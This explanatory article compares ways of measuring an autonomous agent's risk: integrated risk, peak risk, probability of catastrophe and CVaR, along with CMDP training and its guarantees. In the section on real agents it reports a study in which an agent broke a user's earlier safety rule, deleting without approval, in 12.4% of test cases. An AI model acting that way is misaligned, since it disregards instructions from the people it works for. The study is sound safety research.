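# Time-integrated risk versus peak risk as objectives for agent safety

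## What are the different ways to add up an agent's risk?

Time-integrated risk and peak risk are two measures of how dangerous an autonomous agent is over a period of operation. Integrated risk adds up the danger of every moment in the period. Peak risk is the danger of the single worst moment. Anyone who trains or supervises such an agent has to choose a measure before setting a limit, and the choice can reverse which of two agents is judged safer. Two alternatives are the probability that the agent ever causes a catastrophe within the period and the average result of its worst runs, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR).

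Much of the formal work belongs to safe reinforcement learning, the study of how to train agents by trial and error while keeping them within safety limits. The field has no agreed meaning of "safe". Bista (2026) lists seven meanings in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* and warns against treating them as one. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) describe seven commonly used mathematical forms of safety limit and say the choice among them depends on the problem.

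### One agent, two plans

Suppose a company puts an AI agent in charge of its servers for 1,000 hours, about six weeks. The agent installs updates, moves data and deletes old files. A *run* is one complete stretch of operation (many papers write "episode" or "trajectory"), and the *horizon* is the period over which the company counts risk, here the full 1,000 hours. The agent picks its actions by a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. Two runs of the same policy can therefore go differently, and hardware failures and customer behavior add more randomness.

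The company can assign each hour a *cost*, a number for how unsafe that hour was. It might be the minutes of downtime, the number of exposed customer records, or 1 if the agent skipped a required approval and 0 if it didn't. The designer chooses the cost, and the mathematics works whether or not it tracks real damage.

The *hazard rate* is the chance per hour that a particular event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. In this example, the event is the permanent loss of the company's main database. The idea comes from reliability engineering. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, lists "hazard rate" as a synonym for the instantaneous failure rate of a non-repairable item. Because the loss of the database is also permanent, hour 900 poses a danger to it only if it survived the first 899.

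The agent could follow one of two plans. Under the steady plan, it constantly makes small changes to live systems, at a hazard of 1 in 100,000 per hour. Under the spiky plan, it works almost entirely on copies, at a hazard of 1 in 10 million per hour, except for one hour when it moves the main database to new machines, at a hazard of 5 in 1,000. The figures are invented, but a company choosing between continuous small changes and one big migration faces roughly this decision.

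### The four measures

*Integrated risk* is the hazard summed over the horizon. Writing $h_t$ for the hazard in hour $t$ and $T$ for the number of hours,

$$\text{integrated risk} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t .$$

The steady plan adds up to 0.0100 and the spiky plan to 0.0051. Most training methods use the same sum with costs in place of hazards. In the field's standard model, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the agent maximises its reward while keeping its expected total cost under a limit.

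*Peak risk* is the largest hazard or cost at any moment of the run:

$$\text{peak risk} = \max_{1 \le t \le T} h_t .$$

Peak risk ranks the two plans in the opposite order. The steady plan peaks at 1 in 100,000 and the spiky plan at 5 in 1,000, which is 500 times higher. Some proposals also apply peak-type limits to whole AI companies. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) analyses one of the four options in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a cap on the existential risk that each leading company may incur in a month, for example 1%. A company can stay within such a cap while its total risk keeps growing. By Gan's arithmetic, a hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which means about an 11% chance of catastrophe, and a second year at the same level brings the chance to about 21%.

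*Probability of catastrophe* is the chance that at least one catastrophe happens before the horizon ends:

$$P = \Pr(\text{a catastrophe happens in some hour } t \le T).$$

This is about 1.0% for the steady plan and 0.51% for the spiky plan. Both are close to the integrated risks, because a survival formula links the two quantities and makes them nearly equal when hazards are small.

*CVaR* needs many runs, or at least a model of many runs. Take the total cost $C$ of each run, rank the runs by it, keep the worst 5% and average them:

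$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{5\%}(C) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,C \text{ over the worst 5\% of runs}\,].$$

*SteinGate* (2026), a paper on training methods, gives the usual reason for using CVaR, which is that under a limit on the average, a policy can offset rare catastrophic runs with many safe ones. Papers differ in what the percentage attached to CVaR refers to. In *Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues (2021) use it for the fraction of bad runs they average over, so the formula above is CVaR at 5%. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), it is the fraction left out, so the same quantity is CVaR at 95%.

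We can compare the two plans by scoring a run 1 if the company loses its database and 0 otherwise. About 10 of 1,000 runs of the steady plan end in the loss. All 10 are among the worst 50 runs, so the average score over those 50 is about 0.20. The spiky plan has about 5 losses, so its average is about 0.10. CVaR adds little here because every catastrophe is equally bad. It separates policies better when some bad runs are much worse than others.

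| Measure | Steady plan | Spiky plan | Which looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated risk | 0.0100 | 0.0051 | Spiky |
| Peak risk, per hour | 1 in 100,000 | 5 in 1,000 | Steady |
| Probability of catastrophe | about 1.0% | about 0.51% | Spiky |
| CVaR, worst 5% of runs | about 0.20 | about 0.10 | Spiky |

With only one kind of loss and hazards this small, integrated risk, probability and CVaR carry nearly the same information, so their agreement is little evidence that they are right and the fourth measure is wrong.

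The ranking also depends on the horizon. The spiky plan takes 98% of its risk in a single hour, while the steady plan takes the same small risk every hour. If the company had counted risk over 400 hours that included the database migration, the steady plan would have accumulated 0.0040, compared with 0.0050 for the spiky plan, and would have looked safer on every measure. The two totals are equal at about 505 hours.

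Risk can also be added up over units other than hours. Gan separates the danger of using an AI model, which grows with every month of use, from the danger of advancing to a stronger model, which grows with each gain in capability, however slowly the gain comes. The server agent has both kinds. If its danger comes from the migrations it performs, running it at half speed halves the hazard per hour but leaves the total for the job unchanged.

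### What is known about real agents

Some evidence suggests that the danger from language-model agents varies over time. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 103 scenarios in which a user states a safety rule, such as asking for approval before deleting any email, talks with the agent about other things, then returns to the task. No one attacks the agent or tries to mislead it. When the rule appeared only in the earlier part of a long conversation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the task and broke the rule in 12.4% of cases. When the latest request repeated the rule, the rate was 1.0%. A server agent with this weakness would be most dangerous during the hours when an old instruction applies and nobody has restated it. The test was built to provoke rule-breaking, so these rates don't measure the hourly hazard in ordinary use.

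It is harder to establish whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that an agent's hazard of failing is constant for each minute the task would take a human, but concluded in 2026 that it declines. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the usual evidence, a curve of success rates against task length, is not enough to tell which is right, because tasks differ in difficulty. Even if every task had its own constant hazard, the long tasks that an agent completes would tend to be the easy ones, so the combined curve would look as if the hazard were falling.

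Running the same task several times supplies some of the missing information. Using repeated runs published by the evaluation group METR, Zhao finds evidence against a constant or falling hazard for five leading models in an older data release. In the newer release, the result depends on how METR obtained its human times, and both results rest on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. These results concern task failures, which are usually harmless. There is far less data on catastrophes, so an operator who claims to know that an agent is "steady" is probably relying on a model of the agent rather than a record of its behaviour.

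### Harm done and harm risked

The word "risk" often refers both to the damage an agent has already caused and to the chance that it will cause a catastrophe later, and an operator needs to keep the two apart. Suppose the steady plan runs its 1,000 hours and the database survives. The harm done is zero, but the integrated risk was still 0.0100, and it would be a mistake to revise that to zero because things went well. The company can find the harm in its logs, but it has to estimate the hazard.

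That estimate is often the weakest part of the calculation. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats an agent's expected harm as the product of the probability of a harmful action, its severity, and how far the damage spreads. The probability comes from a hazard per step. According to the paper, past data on such hazards are thin and unstable because harmful actions are rare and attackers adapt to what defenders have measured.

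A cost can measure harm itself or how close the agent came to harm. Minutes of downtime are harm. In the robot-navigation paper, the cost starts when the robot comes within a danger distance of an obstacle, and the run ends at a shorter distance that counts as a collision. A robot can therefore build up a large total without touching anything. This cost gives the training process a signal before the first crash, but the total measures close approaches, and someone still has to specify how many of them are equivalent to a collision.

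Even with a sensible cost, two policies can have the same expected total cost but different probabilities of disaster. Suppose the server agent incurs a cost of 1 for each hour in which the database has no backup. One policy leaves it without a backup for exactly one hour in every run. Another leaves it without a backup for 100 hours in 1% of runs and never in the rest. Both have an expected total cost of 1, but the chance of ever being without a backup is 100% under the first policy and 1% under the second. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) make the general point for robots that a well-chosen limit on expected total cost can guarantee a limit on the probability of ever leaving the safe region, but that the two kinds of limit are not equivalent.

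### The worst moment and the worst run

"Worst case" is also ambiguous, since it can mean either the worst hour within a run, which peak risk measures, or the worst runs out of many, which CVaR measures. A run can be among the worst 5% by total risk without having a bad hour, because small risks add up, and a run with a terrible hour can still have a modest total.

Chapman and colleagues combine the two. They study systems that have to stay within an operating range, such as a temperature system and a stormwater system. For each run, they measure how far the system strayed outside its range at its worst moment, then average that figure over a chosen fraction of the worst runs. They contrast this with the more common practice of applying CVaR to a run's total cost. So a statement that an agent "meets a CVaR limit" is incomplete without specifying whether the number for each run was a total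 or a maximum.

The result also depends on whether risk is averaged over runs before or after taking the maximum over time. One of the forms in the survey by Wachi and colleagues limits the expected cost at every time step, which can miss peaks because it averages over runs first. If the spiky plan's migration falls in a random hour in each run, the average hazard in every hour is about 5 in a million, roughly half that of the steady plan. An hourly limit of 7 in a million on this average would reject the steady plan and admit the spiky one, although every run of the spiky plan contains an hour at 5 in 1,000. Peak risk, as used here, takes the maximum within each run before averaging, so the same limit on peak risk would reject the spiky plan.

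### Which plan is safer?

That depends on what the company stands to lose. If it has one database and cares only whether the database still exists after six weeks, the probability of catastrophe directly measures the risk it cares about, and the spiky plan is about twice as safe. It hardly matters to this company that the danger comes all at once.

Now suppose that 1,000 banks use the same agent, and that under the spiky plan the supplier schedules the migration for the same hour everywhere. On average, five banks lose their databases in that hour. Under the steady plan, about ten lose them over six weeks, or one about every four days. Ten losses are worse than five if the harm from each loss doesn't depend on the others. But the other banks may be able to take over the customers of one failed bank at a time and not of five at once. In that case, five simultaneous losses could do more damage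 than ten spread out. The hazard rates alone aren't enough to determine which effect is bigger.

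## When does accumulated risk equal the probability of catastrophe?

For the server agent's two plans, the integrated risk and the probability of catastrophe were almost equal. A short derivation shows why, but it relies on conditions that fail in some ordinary situations. When they fail, the two numbers can differ by a factor of ten or more.

### The survival formula

To keep its database for 1,000 hours, the company has to get through hour 1, then hour 2, and so on. With a hazard of $h_t$ in hour $t$, the chance of getting through that hour is $1-h_t$. The chance of getting through all of them is the product, and the probability of catastrophe is whatever remains:

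$$P = 1 - \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - h_t).$$

The hours don't have to be independent. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that each factor is already conditional on no earlier catastrophe, so the chain rule of probability gives the product directly. If something the agent did in hour 20 makes hour 500 more dangerous, $h_{500}$ has to include the extra danger, averaged over the histories in which the database is still there.

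In continuous time, let $S(t)$ be the chance that the database survives to time $t$. During a short interval $dt$, that chance falls by $h(t)\,S(t)\,dt$. So $dS/dt = -h(t)\,S(t)$ with $S(0)=1$, and solving this gives the survival formula:

$$P = 1 - e^{-H}, \qquad H = \int_0^T h(t)\,dt.$$

The formula depends on the hazard curve only through the integrated risk $H$, so two plans with the same $H$ have the same probability of catastrophe, however high either plan's hazard peaks. Ranking plans by $H$ therefore gives the same order as ranking them by $P$, provided the hazards are the true ones.

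For small $H$, the sum is close to the probability because $1-e^{-H} = H - H^2/2 + \dots$, and the error is at most $H^2/2$. The gap grows quickly after that:

| Integrated risk $H$ | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 95% |

$H$ is the number of losses the company should expect if it could restore the database after each one and carry on at the same hazards, so unlike a probability, $H$ can exceed 1. With $H=3$, the company should expect three losses and has about a 5% chance of none.

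### Unlimited horizons

If the hazard is constant, $H = hT$ grows without limit and $P$ approaches 1, however small $h$ is. At the steady plan's hazard of 1 in 100,000 per hour, the company has a 50% chance of having lost its database after about 69,000 hours, or just under eight years, and a 95% chance after 34 years. A claim that an agent's hazard is "acceptable" therefore means little unless it specifies a time horizon.

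*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Toby Ord, 2025) applies the same formula to task failures and proposes that their hazard rate is constant. If so, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of its half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. For 99% success, the length falls to about 1/69 of the half-life.

A falling hazard does not necessarily prevent eventual failure. Zhao describes later analyses that fitted the curve $S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$, in which the hazard falls over time if $\kappa$ is below 1. In one of them, $\kappa$ was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. Even at 0.6, $(t/s)^{\kappa}$ grows without limit, so an agent that followed this curve would fail eventually. An agent has a chance of never failing only if its total hazard over all time is finite. For example, a hazard of 1% in the first year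 that halves every year adds up to 2%, so the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is just under 2%.

The certainty of eventual catastrophe can also be irrelevant in practice. If the hazard were 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on, its sum would grow without bound, but the probability of catastrophe would take more than $10^{29}$ years to reach 50%.

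### Violations that come in clusters

People who train agents seldom know the hazards. They usually count violations, meaning steps at which the agent was outside its limits, and one run can contain many. If $N$ is the number of violations in a run, then

$$\Pr(N \ge 1) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[N] = \sum_{t} \Pr(\text{violation at step } t).$$

This is the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality. It holds however the violations depend on each other, which makes it attractive to anyone who doesn't know the dependence. How loose it is follows from another identity:

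$$\mathbb{E}[N] = \Pr(N \ge 1) \times \mathbb{E}[N \mid N \ge 1].$$

The expected total overstates the chance of any violation by exactly the average number of violations in the runs that have at least one.

Suppose one policy commits ten violations in 1 run of every 100, and another commits one violation in each of 10 runs of every 100. Both average 0.1 violations per run, so CMDP training, which limits the expected total, treats them as equal. But the chance of any violation in a run is 1% for the first policy and 10% for the second. That difference is enormous if a single violation can destroy a database. If a violation instead causes an hour of downtime, and every hour does the same harm, the two policies are equally bad and the expected total is the right thing to limit.

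Accumulated risk equals the probability of catastrophe when a run can contain at most one violation. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard device for limits that an agent must never break, in which any violation sends the agent to a failure state it cannot leave. If entering that state costs 1 and staying there costs nothing, the undiscounted expected total cost equals the probability of failure. This model suits the loss of a database better than it suits a robot that leans too far and then recovers, because it ignores everything that happens after the lean.

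Mestres and colleagues use the union bound to get a probability limit from the ordinary total. They want a robot to stay inside a safe region for all $T+1$ steps of a run with probability at least $1-\delta$. Each unsafe step adds $1-\delta/(T+1)$ to the total, each safe step subtracts $\delta/(T+1)$, and the expected total must be zero or less. If $N$ is the number of unsafe steps, the total for a run is $N-\delta$, so the requirement is $\mathbb{E}[N] \le \delta$. By the union bound, the chance of ever leaving the safe region is then at most $\delta$.

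The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose $\delta = 5\%$ and a policy spends ten steps outside the safe region in 1% of its runs. Its chance of leaving is 1%, well within the limit, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.1, which is above the limit, so it fails the cost condition. The condition penalizes a policy for how long its bad runs stay unsafe, even when the user only cares how many bad runs there are.

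Their method can also use the probability limit directly, but in the robot trials this tended to stall learning, possibly because a single yes-or-no signal for a whole run carries so little information. They trained with the step-by-step cost instead, smoothed so that the robot also gained by staying away from the edge of the safe region. They set $\delta$ to 10% for a Unitree G1 humanoid and 5% for a small Crazyflie drone. In simulation, the humanoid learned to walk with far fewer violations than under the same kind of training without a safety limit, and eventually earned comparable reward. It also learned to squat and crawl within its height limits. The learned policies then ran on the physical robots without further training, and the drone avoided obstacles and stayed inside its arena. An ordinary penalty for unsafe behaviour did about as well on the squatting task once its weight was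 right, but the right weight varied between tasks and there was no obvious way to pick it in advance.

The case for the method on these robots rests on the measured violation rates, because the mathematical guarantee is weak in these trials. The trials discounted future costs by 1% per step, and the guarantee weakens as discounting increases. For a ten-second humanoid run of 500 steps with $\delta = 10\%$, the paper's formula gives an upper bound of about 3 on the probability, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't meet some of the theory's assumptions and that the guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed.

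### Failures with a common cause

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the server agent has a hidden flaw, such as misreading one backup setting. With the flaw, its hazard is 0.01 per hour. Without it, the hazard is zero. Over 1,000 hours a flawed agent accumulates an integrated risk of 10 and almost surely loses the database, while a sound agent never does. The probability of catastrophe is

$$0.01 \times (1 - e^{-10}) \approx 1.0\%.$$

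Suppose an analyst averages the hazards first. The average is $0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$ per hour, which adds up to 0.1 over 1,000 hours and gives a 9.5% probability of catastrophe.

The analyst's mistake is to use 0.0001 for every hour. It is correct only at the start. A hazard is conditional on survival, and survival is evidence that the agent is sound. After 100 hours without a loss, the chance that the agent has the flaw is down to 0.37%, and after 500 hours it is about 0.007%. The hazard falls in proportion. Added up properly over 1,000 hours, it comes to 0.01005, and the survival formula then gives 1.0%, as it should. More generally, when the integrated risk $H$ differs from run to run,

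$$P = 1 - \mathbb{E}[e^{-H}] \;\le\; 1 - e^{-\mathbb{E}[H]},$$

because the exponential curve is convex. So averaging the hazards first can overstate the danger from a single agent but can't understate it. Zhao's argument about mixtures of easy and hard tasks relies on the same sorting effect, which Zhao traces to work in demography from 1979 onwards.

How much a clean trial lowers the estimated risk depends on the source of the hazard. Two agents could both start with a hazard of 0.0001 per hour, one because its hazard is constant and the other because it might have the flaw. After a clean 500-hour trial, the chance of a catastrophe in the next 1,000 hours is still 9.5% for the first agent but only about 0.007% for the second. The reduction is this large only if the trial conditions would have triggered the flaw had it been present.

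It matters even more when there are many copies. If 1,000 banks run the same agent and the flaw belongs to the shared model, there is a 1% chance that at least one bank loses its database, and if one does, nearly all do. If each bank's agent instead had its own independent 1% chance of a flaw, at least one loss would be almost certain, and there would typically be about ten. The expected number of losses is ten in both cases. A regulator can't determine which situation it faces from that number alone, or from the probability of at least one loss alone.

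Roboticists have had to be more explicit about dependence, because they estimate collision risk along a path. *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (Paiola, Grioli and Bicchi, 2023) matches the assumption to the physical situation. When rocks fall at random in a mine, each moment brings a new danger, so it is reasonable to multiply the chances of surviving each one. A robot boat in a minefield faces danger only from water it has not yet covered. A pillar whose position is fixed but unknown is a single uncertainty, so the collision probability is the chance that it stands in the area the robot sweeps. After one safe trip, repeating exactly the same path adds no risk. The server agent's misread setting is more like the pillar, and random hardware faults are more like the rocks.

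### Finer time steps

Robot planners often know the chance $p_i$ that the robot overlaps an obstacle at point $i$ on its path, since its exact position is uncertain. The obvious next step is to add these chances up, or to multiply the chances of being clear. Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, show that both calculations go wrong as the points get closer together. In the model they use, every point on a path has at least some small chance $\varepsilon$ of collision. With $k$ points,

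$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \ge k\varepsilon \to \infty, \qquad 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-p_i) \ge 1-(1-\varepsilon)^k \to 1,$$

whatever the true risk is. In one simulated example, with about 100 points along the path, the true collision probability was about 1%. The sum put it at about 23% and the product at about 20%.

The sum of $p_i$ depends on the length of the time step, because $p_i$ is the chance of being in collision at a given instant, not a hazard. Halving the step roughly halves the chance that a collision *begins* during it, so twice as many steps give the same total, but it doesn't reduce the chance of *being* in collision at a given instant. If a steering error would put the robot inside a wall for one second, a planner that checks ten times a second counts ten collisions, and one that checks a hundred times counts a hundred. This is the clustering problem again, and the clusters grow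 as the steps get shorter. Steps that are too long cause an undercount, because the robot can clip a corner between two checks.

In *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling* (2020), Frey, Steiner and How measured how much the union bound overestimates collision risk for a simulated car in 100 randomly generated environments. The average collision probability in repeated simulations was 0.26. The union bound was too high by an average of 2.98, which gave a mean "probability" of more than 3. Their alternative counts, for each interval, only the probability that the car is safe at the start and collides before the end. On 50 further trajectories, planned to keep the risk under 10%, the true collision probability averaged 3.2%. Their estimate was too high by an average of 0.6 percentage points, compared with 48 for the union bound. Their estimate took about a third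 of a second to compute, while 1,000 simulated runs took 39 seconds.

The new estimate is less cautious than the union bound. In 14% of those 50 cases, it fell more than 5% below the simulated value, which the union bound never did. Other researchers keep a strict upper bound but subtract some of the double counting. *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2021) does this with Hunter's inequality, which removes overlaps between pairs of steps. As the sampling rate rises, the union bound quickly reaches the useless value of 1, but the bound based on Hunter's inequality does not. *Upper Bounds for Continuous-Time End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2022) derives bounds that also cover the time between steps, for robots with linear dynamics.

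The server company could make the same mistake when counting violations in its logs. Ten hours without a backup count as ten violations if it samples hourly and 600 if it samples every minute. Multiplying each violation by the time between samples corrects for the sampling rate, but it gives the time spent without a backup rather than the probability of ever being without one. To estimate that probability, the company should record whether each run had any time without a backup.

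### Learning without a fatal mistake

An agent that runs for a very long time needs its hazard to fall fast enough for the total to stay small. Learning ought to lower the hazard, but most learning algorithms work by trying actions to see what happens, which is no use if the wrong action is fatal. Plaut and colleagues study an agent that can ask a mentor for help. At each step it sees an input and either acts or asks, in which case the mentor shows what they would do. The payoff $\mu_t$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step given none so far, or $1-h_t$ in the notation used here. The agent's objective is the product of the payoffs, and its regret is the gap between the mentor's chance of survival and its own:

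$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t^{\text{mentor}} - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t .$$

The agent never observes $\mu_t$ and can learn about it only from the mentor's answers.

Standard learning theory adds up payoffs instead and requires only that the average regret per step go to zero. This is far too weak when mistakes are fatal. Suppose the agent's extra hazard is $1/\sqrt{T}$ per step. The average goes to zero as $T$ grows, but the total is $\sqrt{T}$. Over 10,000 steps, that means a hazard of 1% per step and an integrated risk of about 100, so catastrophe is almost certain. Plaut and colleagues require the total gap to go to zero.

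The first result is that, in the worst case, any agent whose requests for help become rare relative to the number of steps $T$ is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections, each with its own safe action, so that the agent learns nothing about one section by asking about another. The agent mostly meets sections it has never asked about and has to guess. The proof also assumes local generalization, which means that what the mentor does for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input. This limits the hazard of a wrong guess to at most $1/(2f)$, where $f$ is the number of sections. If there were as many sections as steps, even an agent that guessed wrong every time would survive with a probability of about 61% or more. If there are fewer sections than steps, but still many more than the agent has asked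 about, the total hazard grows without limit as $T$ increases.

The positive result applies when the mentor's behaviour is simple enough that standard methods could learn it if mistakes were harmless. The agent keeps a weighted set of candidate policies, occasionally asks the mentor at random, and lowers the weight of candidates that don't match the answers. It also asks when it is about to take an action and the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose that action. The weighting limits the number of mistakes, and asking about unfamiliar inputs limits the harm from each one. The regret and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks then both go to zero. Plaut and colleagues prove the same kind of bound for the sum of payoffs.

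How quickly the regret shrinks depends on $n$, the number of dimensions needed to describe an input. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it shrinks as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$. With one dimension, halving the regret takes 8 times as many steps. With ten, it takes about two million times as many, and the number of questions grows almost in proportion to $T$. Real agents' inputs have far more than ten dimensions, so the theorem is better read as a proof that safe learning is possible than as a forecast of how much supervision an agent would need. Small regret means only that the agent does about as well as the mentor, so it offers little assurance if the mentor is unsafe.

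An agent whose only goal is to avoid catastrophe could often succeed by doing nothing. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to an agent that must also earn reward in a world where some mistakes are permanent. The paper compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, and proves that the average gap per step goes to zero while requests for help become rare. An average is strict enough here because an agent that suffers a catastrophe halfway through, ending all further reward, loses an amount proportional to $T$. The average gap can therefore vanish only if the chance of such a catastrophe vanishes too.

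## What is guaranteed when training limits the total cost?

The CMDP's limit on expected total cost is appealing partly because a trainer can replace it with a penalty on each unit of cost and, in theory, lose nothing. But the guarantee covers only an average over runs, and common ways of adding up the cost weaken it further.

### The constrained problem

The usual reference for the CMDP is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. At step $t$ the agent is in state $s_t$, takes action $a_t$, earns a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ and incurs a cost $c(s_t,a_t)$. The trainer looks for the policy that solves

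$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d .$$

Here $d$ is the cost limit, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, slightly below 1, that makes later steps count for less.

Both totals depend on the policy only through how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. The *occupation measure* records this as a share of all (discounted) steps:

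$$\rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

Each action in each state has a fixed cost, so the expected total cost is $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,\rho(s,a)$. The expected total reward has the same form, so both are linear in $\rho$. They are not linear in the policy's action probabilities, because the agent's current action affects which states it reaches later.

Linearity matters because an agent can mix policies. Suppose the server agent has a fast policy, which earns a reward of 10 and leaves the database without a backup for 40 hours per run, and a careful policy, which earns 6 and leaves it without one for 10 hours. If the agent flips a coin before each run to choose between them, its visits on average lie halfway between those of the two policies, and so do its totals, with a reward of 8 and a cost of 25 hours. If the limit is 25 hours, no other mix of these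 two policies earns more while staying within it.

### Replacing the limit with a price

Instead of enforcing the limit, the trainer can charge the agent a price $\lambda \ge 0$, called a Lagrange multiplier, for each unit of cost above $d$ and credit it for each unit below. Writing $R(\pi)$ and $C(\pi)$ for the expected total reward and cost, the agent's score becomes

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = R(\pi) - \lambda\,(C(\pi)-d).$$

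This is an ordinary training problem with no limit on total cost. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that with the right penalty per unit of cost, its best score equals the highest reward achievable within the limit.

1. A policy within the limit never pays a net charge, so its score is at least its reward. At any price, the highest score over all policies is therefore at least the best reward available under the limit.
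2. The trainer can look for the price at which this upper bound is lowest. The remaining distance between the bound and the best reward is the *duality gap*.
3. Let $P(d)$ be the best reward available at limit $d$. Because any two policies can be mixed, $P$ at a point halfway between two limits is at least the average of its values at those limits. $P$ is therefore concave, meaning that its curve has no dents.
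4. A straight line can touch a concave curve at one point and lie on or above it everywhere else. The slope of that line at the chosen limit is the right price. No policy lies above the line, so none can score more than $P(d)$ at that price, and the gap is zero.

The proof also requires bounded rewards and at least one policy that stays strictly below the limit. In the server example, the penalty is 2/15 per hour. The fast policy scores $10 - \tfrac{2}{15}(40-25) = 8$ and the careful one scores $6 - \tfrac{2}{15}(10-25) = 8$, both equal to the mixture's reward. If the company forbade mixing, the best reward within the limit would be 6 but the bound would still be 8, leaving a gap of 2.

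Neural networks can represent only some policies, but Paternain and colleagues show that this restriction has little effect. If a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within $\varepsilon$ in every state, the occupation measure of its match differs from the original policy's by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or $100\varepsilon$ at a discount factor of 0.99. Training may still fail to find that match.

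The proof does not cover limits on peak cost, because peak cost is not a sum over visits. The gap can also be positive when the agent must meet its limit under every plausible version of an uncertain environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which the gap is positive and shrinks to zero once the uncertainty is removed.

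### From a price to a policy

Nobody knows the right price in advance, so most algorithms adjust it during training. After each batch of runs with average cost $\hat C_k$, the trainer sets

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(\hat C_k - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The price rises while the agent overspends and falls while it underspends. Between price changes, an ordinary learning algorithm improves the policy at the current price. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, takes a different route. As Mhamed and Gu (2023), in *SCPO*, describe it, CPO solves an approximate version of the constrained problem at each update and computes a fresh multiplier every time. It needs more computation than the simpler methods, and errors in the approximation can hurt its performance.

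Even the exact penalty may not be enough to identify the best policy. At 2/15 per hour, the half-and-half mixture has the same score as the fast policy, the careful policy and every other mixture of the two. With a slightly lower penalty the fast policy scores highest, and with a slightly higher one the careful policy does.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows how common this problem could be. In its example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in another region. If training gives the requirements the right weights, all policies score equally, and with any other weights the best policy breaks at least one requirement. An ordinary algorithm keeps switching between bad policies that meet the requirements only on average. In the paper's experiment, the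 policy took roughly 8,000 batches of experience to respond after a weight crossed the critical value.

Their solution is to include the current weight on each requirement in the agent's state and keep adjusting the weights after deployment. The weights then record which requirement the agent has been falling short of. With probability 1, the agent's long-run averages satisfy the requirements. In a simulated test with four regions, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps satisfied them.

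An operator who wants to deploy one fixed policy needs a guarantee about the final policy that training produces. Researchers call this last-iterate convergence and are still working on it. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) develops a framework for it that adds a regularising term to stabilise learning. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) also aims for last-iterate convergence.

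A guarantee that holds only at convergence doesn't cover the policies that the agent tries during training. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee et al., 2026) counts CPO among the many methods that ensure safety only once training has converged. The paper's own algorithm draws a set of models of the environment that might be true and accepts only policies that meet the limit in all of them. With high probability, this keeps expected cost within the limit in every training episode, under assumptions that include the trainer already knowing enough to identify a safe policy. The algorithm still limits only expected cost, so it has the same weaknesses as other limits on averages.

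### Clean runs can offset terrible ones

Because a CMDP limits only the average total cost, an agent can concentrate its violations in a few runs. With runs of 1,000 steps, a cost of 1 per unsafe step and a limit of 25, it can be unsafe at every step in 1 run out of 40 and still comply, as long as the other 39 runs have no unsafe steps.

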